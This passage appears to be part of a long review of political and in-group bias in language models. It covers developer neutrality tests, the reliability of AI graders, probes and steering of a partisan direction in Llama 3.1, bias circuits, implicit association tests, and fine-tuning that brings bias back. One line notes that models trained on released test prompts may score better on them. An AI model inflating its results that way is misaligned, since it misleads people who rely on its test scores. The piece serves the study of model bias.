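System prompts may explain part of the gap. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which includes instructions to be balanced on political questions. The Post sent its questions directly to the models with a system prompt that covered only length and style. Westwood and colleagues found that an instruction to be neutral changes how slanted a model's answers seem, so the Post may have measured how Claude answers without the instructions that usually limit its slant.

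The rankings of companies are more consistent across the tests. Google's models scored highest in Anthropic's 2025 test, were rated the most neutral by the public and gave the most balanced answers in the Post's test. OpenAI's models came second to last in Anthropic's test, were rated the most slanted by the public and gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test. The Post's test and the public ratings use the same questions, so they are not independent. Grok is the exception, since it scored 96% on Anthropic's test in 2025 but gave purely left-leaning answers to 40% of the Post's questions in 2026.

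### AI graders of political text

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a language model to grade answers, because having people read thousands of political essays each time a model changes would be impractical. To check its grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers. The two graders agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise.

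Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass and two graders who passed most pairs at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Their actual agreement was only a little over halfway from 82% to 100%.

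When the two AI graders disagreed, it was unclear which standard was right. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer had clearly better arguments, evidence and structure, while Claude failed them. Llama 4, which had the weakest score in 2025, was also the model whose score depended most on the choice of grader. Agreement between the graders also can't reveal a bias they share. If both learned from similar text to treat one side's vocabulary as neutral, neither will flag an essay that uses it.

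Models also often misjudge the political leaning of texts. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Ceron's labelling models, by contrast, missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. An AI grader could therefore exaggerate a left lean or hide it, so developers need to compare each grader's labels with those of people from both parties.

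A model's preference for its own writing matters less here than elsewhere, because when Claude grades two essays by Claude, it should favor the style of both. But the grader and the model that wrote the essays may also judge the same side's evidence to be better, which could lead the grader to rate an unequal pair as fair.

### Developers who grade themselves

Anthropic trains its models to treat opposing views equally and then tests whether they do. A high score shows that the training met its target, but not that the target was the right one. A developer also chooses the topics, the grader, the pass mark and which results to publish.

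Anthropic reduces these problems by releasing its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the 2025 test. It also published results in which two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some evidence that the test wasn't rigged. OpenAI published sample questions and a shortened version of its grading instructions, which isn't enough to repeat its test. But other developers can train on the prompts Anthropic released, and their models may then do better on those prompts than on new ones. The best remedy would be an outside organisation that keeps its questions secret and has people from both parties grade some of the answers.

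Both developers' tests also leave out important parts of ordinary use. Anthropic's test covers only single exchanges with short prompts, but in Timoneda's study the models' positions shifted over several turns as users revealed their views. OpenAI's test excludes answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce another slant.

### Beyond American parties and political essays

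Anthropic's 2025 test covers mainly American politics. OpenAI also started with American English. It says early results suggest the same five kinds of bias appear in other regions, but that doesn't mean its models are equally fair there.

A test with two sides can miss bias in a country with many parties. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon tested how well models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the traditional parties of the left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. Comparing only the main left-wing and right-wing parties would have missed this pattern. A mirrored test for sects or castes would need its own pairs, written by people who know which requests are equivalent.

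Political tests also reveal little about in-group favouritism. In these tests, a model writes for different users, but it never belongs to a group or divides anything between insiders and outsiders. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both scored 99% for political even-handedness, but in Chen's experiments Sonnet readily copied its group's favouritism and Opus mostly did not.

A test of mirrored pairs can miss hostility that a model expresses equally toward both parties. If a model wrote one essay calling Democrats traitors and another calling Republicans traitors, with equal skill and evidence, a grader following Anthropic's criteria could pass the pair. OpenAI's measure of escalation would be more likely to detect this hostility, at least when the user's own words were hostile.

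## What training leaves inside the model

A test score measures what a model writes, but two models can write the same balanced answer and still differ internally. One may have no internal record of which side an argument favours, while the other has a detailed record that training has stopped from affecting the text. Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, calls neutrality in what a model writes *functional neutrality* and neutrality in its internal representations *structural neutrality*. If training achieves only functional neutrality, the bias could come back when somebody words a request differently or trains the model further.

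### Probes, autoencoders and steering

Tam studied Llama 3.1 8B, which passes text through 32 layers. Each layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. Researchers use three main tools to work out what these numbers mean.

A *linear probe* tests whether hidden states contain particular information, such as an author's party. The researcher collects hidden states for texts by authors whose party is known, and a simple program finds a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. The score is the sum of each number times its weight, and it should be high for one party and low for the other. With only two numbers, 3 and 1, and weights of 0.5 and −1, the score would be 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Together the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a text's hidden state lies along it. A successful probe shows that the hidden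 states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's hidden states into simpler parts, called features. In Tam's work, it learns 32,768 features, each a direction in the hidden-state space, and rebuilds each hidden state from only 64 of them. Because so few are active at once, many features correspond to a recognisable subject, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

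*Steering* tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its hidden state. If larger multiples of the "Republican" direction make the text more Republican, the direction has a causal effect.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) applied these tools to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, using 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

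Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model contains much more partisan information than its answers show. There is a gap, but it is smaller than it looks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from comparing pairs of tweets. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the probe would classify about 85% of single tweets correctly. The probe was also trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples.

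Steering along the whole direction could reverse the model's position. When Tam pushed the model to the left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer way to cover every American. When Tam pushed it to the right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers, in an apparently invented quotation from a real Republican congressman. Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that are not openly political. Asked for the best places to move to, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on home energy hardly changed.

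The effects were uneven. Even when steered to the right, the model still wrote against repealing Obamacare, and several answers kept a political lean after the direction was removed. Tam tried 150 prompts but gives examples instead of a count of how often the model changed sides, and does not compare the results with equally strong steering in random directions. The direction evidently influences the text, but it is unclear how reliably.

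### The same model before and after tuning

Tam's later paper, *The Neutral Mask*, compares this model with its base version. Tam gave both models the 84 unfinished sentences. The base model's completions were partisan, while the tuned model's were balanced. Tam also scored both models' hidden states at layer 18 along the same partisan direction.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
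| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |

The range shrank by more than 75%, and the standard deviation, which reflects all 84 prompts, fell by about 70%. The range alone would be weaker evidence because it depends on only two prompts, which for the base model were about the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal American Civil Liberties Union.

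Tam then picked out five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration and campaigning for progressive laws. Some were active on a few prompts in the base model, but all five had exactly zero activation on all 84 prompts in the tuned model.

The tuned model's answers were balanced, but their average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero. Tam traces part of this to a feature for formal writing with numbered points. The tuned model writes that way constantly, and 18 of the 20 tweets that activated the feature most were by Republicans. Tam attributes a larger part, 0.114, to a constant that reflects where congressional tweets fall on average. That doesn't fit Tam's other figures, because Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086, so the overall average must be below 0.080.

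Finally, Tam steered both models along single features. When steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the tuned model described their aims neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text the model writes.

### Whether the structure survives tuning

The probe found a representation of party in the tuned model, so its presence there is well established. The claim that this structure survived tuning also depends on what the base model represented, and Tam trained no probe on that model. Tam accepts that the base model's scores therefore shouldn't be read as partisan. Training a second probe on the base model and comparing the two directions would show whether tuning kept the old structure, altered it or built a new one.

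The silence of the five features in the tuned model is also a limited finding, because it covers only 84 short prompts. Tam identified the features from the tweets that activated them most in that model, so they do become active when it reads partisan text. They were rarely active even in the base model, and one of them responded to prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car as well as to prompts about abortion.

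The narrower range, 0.399, is also hard to interpret because it is still more than twice the 0.166 gap between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one. Much of the variation between prompts must come from something other than party.

A difference in prompt format could explain part of the result. Developers normally wrap a request to a tuned model in a chat template, which adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A base model just receives the text. *The Neutral Mask* doesn't specify which format the tuned model received, but the model's answers suggest a template. Given "Donald Trump's presidency was", it began a new sentence, as if replying to someone. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with "Vermont in the U.S. Senate".

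If the later study did use a template, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt as the earlier one did, it read the tuned model at the same closing marker all 84 times and the base model at a different word for almost every prompt. That difference alone could narrow the scores, reduce the number of active features and keep features tied to particular topics from activating. The template could also explain why steering changed the tuned model's text in one study and not in the other, since a tuned model given an unfinished sentence without a template tends to behave more like a base model. Running both models with and without the template would be an easy way to settle the question.

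The strength of the steering also differed. At the strongest setting in the later study, steering a single feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction. Steering one feature may simply have been too weak to change the tuned model's text, although it did change the base model's. Tam also steered along the whole direction as a control, but reports only how far the score moved, not what the models wrote. Those answers would be the best evidence on whether tuning had cut the connection.

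The scores moved equally in both models because adding a fixed amount of a direction changes the score along it by a fixed amount. Tam also treats this as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond to steering, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

So the tuned model can tell the parties apart, and a strong enough push can make it write like either of them, at least in some formats. This suggests that tuning may disconnect partisanship instead of deleting it, though the results come from one small model. That reading also fits a 2024 study that Tam cites, in which Andrew Lee and colleagues found that DPO bypassed a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

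### The circuits behind "we" and "they"

Prama and colleagues looked for the internal connections that make completions warmer after "we" than after "they". They treated each model as a network of components joined by connections called edges, of which GPT-2 Small has 32,491 and Llama-3 8B has 542,257. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates how much each edge contributes to the bias:

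1. They give the model a prompt such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and record what every edge carries.
2. They repeat this with a corrupted prompt, in which "abc" replaces "liberals" or "they" replaces "we".
3. They measure bias from the probability that the model gives to happy next words minus the probability it gives to unhappy ones.
4. For each edge, they multiply the difference between the two runs by how sensitive the bias measure is to that edge.

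Suppose an edge carries 2.0 with the original prompt and 0.5 with the corrupted one, and the bias measure rises by 0.1 for each extra unit the edge carries. The edge's score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which estimates how much the bias measure would change if the researchers swapped the edge's value. Estimating the scores this way means they don't have to run half a million separate trials.

The edges behind warmth towards "us" and coldness towards "them" only partly overlapped. Of the 300 most important edges for each, the two biases shared 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 7B and 33% in Llama-3 8B. By chance they would share less than 1%. This roughly parallels Brewer's distinction between favouritism and hostility in people, although the measure only counts happy and unhappy words.

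Prama and colleagues describe the bias as concentrated in few edges. But when only the top 30 edges were left intact, the bias score differed from the full model's by 61 to 86%, depending on the model and the kind of bias. If the score fell, as seems likely, the top 30 edges carry at most two-fifths of the bias, which is a large share for 30 edges out of thousands, and other edges carry the rest.

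They then retrained the models with ION, which teaches a model to prefer neutral rewrites of biased sentences, and looked for the important edges again. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of them. Llama-3 kept none of its in-group edges, but it kept 84% of the edges that mattered most for both biases combined. In a control experiment, training on the works of Shakespeare left Llama-2 with only 2% of its original in-group edges, so a model can lose these edges through training that has nothing to do with bias. The bias could also change while the edges stay the same, because the same connections can carry different values. The paper gives no bias scores for these models after ION, so there is no way to tell from it whether changes in the edges go with changes in behaviour.

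Prama and colleagues also replaced the values carried by the top 1% of edges with values from the corrupted prompts. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. The table shows the percentage fall in the bias score and in the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Bias, top edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
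|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

Patching the top edges lowered bias two to four times as much as patching random ones, so these edges contribute more to it. But patching them also raised Llama-3's perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 101,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of word pieces a model is choosing between at each step, and picking at random from Llama-3's whole vocabulary would give 128,256. A model with perplexity near that level can hardly write a sentence.

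Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways for bias are entangled with those for language in general. That may be true, but patching random edges lowered HellaSwag scores about as much as patching the bias edges did, and raised perplexity even more, so the damage mainly shows how destructive this kind of patching is. The result still rules out the simplest fix, in which a developer finds the "us and them" circuit in a finished model and removes it.

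### Models that pass explicit tests

Researchers can't inspect the hidden states of most commercial models, so they look for signs of hidden bias in the models' behaviour. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who deny being prejudiced. Their best-known solution is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words when, for example, women's names share a key with career words, and then when they share a key with family words.

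Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this test for language models. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

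GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests, answering 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly. But in one association test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight preference-trained models.

The models also made biased choices. When GPT-4 had to assign a Black candidate and a white candidate to an executive job and a secretarial job, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. It was less biased when it considered one person at a time. The models refused about a fifth of these decisions but never refused the word-list tasks, so training had apparently taught them to recognize some risky decisions but not the associations behind them.

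The word lists are weaker evidence of prejudice than they seem. Given two names and a list with two obvious kinds of word, a model may treat the task as a puzzle and sort the words by stereotype to solve it. A model that does this knows the stereotype, as most adults do, but doesn't necessarily act on it. The job decisions are more worrying, although the model had to give one of the two people the lower post.

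Newer models still show the associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average bias scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
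| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and barely changed the others. The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the fall there. Reasoning did not reduce associations without social content, such as the link between the word "cause" and unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values the models learned during training rather than weakening associations in general. If so, Claude's neutrality here is functional: the association appears when the model answers at once, but a learned norm overrides it when the model can reason first.

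*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used the same test to measure how strongly models linked words from Straattaal, a Dutch street dialect that draws on the languages of migrants, with the names of people from migrant families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. The stronger models may know more about the dialect, which did develop in contact with migrant communities, so a high score on this test could reflect knowledge as easily as prejudice.

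The study also compared simulated group members with real ones, which most persona studies don't do. Relative to standard Dutch, Dutch people who spoke Straattaal rated it about 21 points more favourably than people who didn't. When Oldenhof and colleagues told models to answer as speakers or non-speakers, the gap was 68 points. In this study, the models exaggerated how much people favour their own group's speech.

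A model's bias ranking can also reverse from one test to another. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The models then chose between pairs of otherwise identical candidates from different regions. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings varied least by region and GLM-5.2's varied most. In the choices, Sonnet 5 was one of the two most biased models and GLM-5.2 was the least biased.

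In the three education tasks, Sonnet 5's choices had a standard deviation of 0.30. A model would get the same figure if it ranked all 34 regions and always picked the candidate from the higher-ranked one. But when two candidates are identical, even a faint preference can decide every choice, so the figure doesn't show that Sonnet 5 strongly prefers some regions. The preference might have no effect if the less favoured candidate were slightly better qualified. Di and colleagues could measure its strength by gradually improving that candidate's qualifications until the choice changed.

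Simulated behaviour can also differ from stated judgements. In the 2025 study *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, GPT-4o showed significant bias in one of 12 cases when asked outright, but in 11 of 12 when agents with assigned backgrounds acted out a scenario. Some of that difference is probably due to role-play. Of these association studies, only the comparison of simulated dialect speakers tests whether a model favours a group it belongs to.

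### Whether later training brings the bias back

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, which could undo earlier training. No study appears to have tested whether in-group favouritism returns after this fine-tuning, though there is some evidence on stereotypes and other kinds of unfairness.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless code data lowered both safety and fairness overall. The effect was much larger in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models only on answers that were acceptable in their original setting. The models' failure rates on a test of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before this training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

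According to the paper, the models applied behaviour that was right in one setting to another where it was wrong. In a hypothetical case, a model trained to describe men's and women's roles accurately in Victorian novels might apply the same roles to a modern office. A developer who checked each training example separately would find nothing to remove. The experiment paired each kind of training data with a test designed for it, so it shows that this transfer can happen, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

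Neither paper shows that an *old* bias came back. The models might have learned a new one, as the GPT-2 models did when Hu and colleagues trained them on partisan tweets. Researchers could test this by training a debiased model and a model that never had the bias on the same mildly biased text. If the debiased model became biased after far fewer examples, some of the old structure probably survived the debiasing.

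*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) supports Tam's general picture that structure survives training, with evidence from far more models. It tracks social biases across more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training, including 25 mixtures of pretraining data. The biases appeared very early in pretraining and stayed mostly stable afterwards. The researchers also moved internal activations from one copy of a model to another, and found that largely the same parts contributed to the bias after later training.

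The paper concludes that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Its evidence does not establish this, because the ordinary training that follows pretraining is seldom aimed at these biases. Salimian and colleagues raised the share of unbiased answers in one Llama model from 55% to 89% with fine-tuning alone. Still, the lasting structure is a reason to doubt how far such gains extend to new situations, and to retest a model after every later round of training.

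### What functional neutrality is worth

Only what a chatbot writes affects the people who ask it about abortion. If it treats both sides fairly, whoever asks and however they word the question, a partisan direction in its hidden states at layer 18 does them no harm.

Fairness that depends on recognising a sensitive situation fails when the model doesn't recognise one. InstructGPT's answers were careful when a prompt used the word "Muslim" but not when it used Muslim names, and GPT-4 avoided open stereotypes but still steered a Black candidate towards the secretarial job. Tam worries that a user's politics could build up in the hidden state over a conversation and push the model towards one side. Models tailor answers to a user's politics, but neither of Tam's papers tests whether the partisan direction causes this.

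Deliberate steering is a smaller concern. Users of a closed commercial model can't access its hidden states. Anyone can steer an open model such as Llama, but they could also fine-tune it on partisan text or ask it for propaganda, so steering gives them little new power.

If structural neutrality means having no representation of partisanship at all, it would make a model less fair. A model can't make the best case for each side without knowing which arguments belong to which. To avoid loaded language, it has to know that "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" appeal to different people. A probe should find a partisan direction in any model that can do these things, just as it would find a direction that separates French from German. Bai and colleagues make a similar point about race. They don't necessarily want a model with no associations, because a "race-blind" model couldn't detect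 stereotypes.

In the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) adds that many associations between groups and activities are true or reflect history. Fine-tuning has to weaken the harmful associations without disturbing the rest, and it changes a model's answers only for certain kinds of input. On this view, nobody should expect a debiased model to pass every test.

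This argument justifies a model knowing about partisanship, but not every use of that knowledge. A model should know that handgun bans divide Americans by party, and that knowledge should not affect how it reads the numbers in Kahan's table. Researchers could test this by steering a model along its partisan direction while it works out which cities did better. If only its tone changed, its knowledge of politics would be separate from its arithmetic. If it started getting the answer wrong when the numbers contradicted the side it was steered towards, its reasoning would be partisan, even if its essays were balanced.
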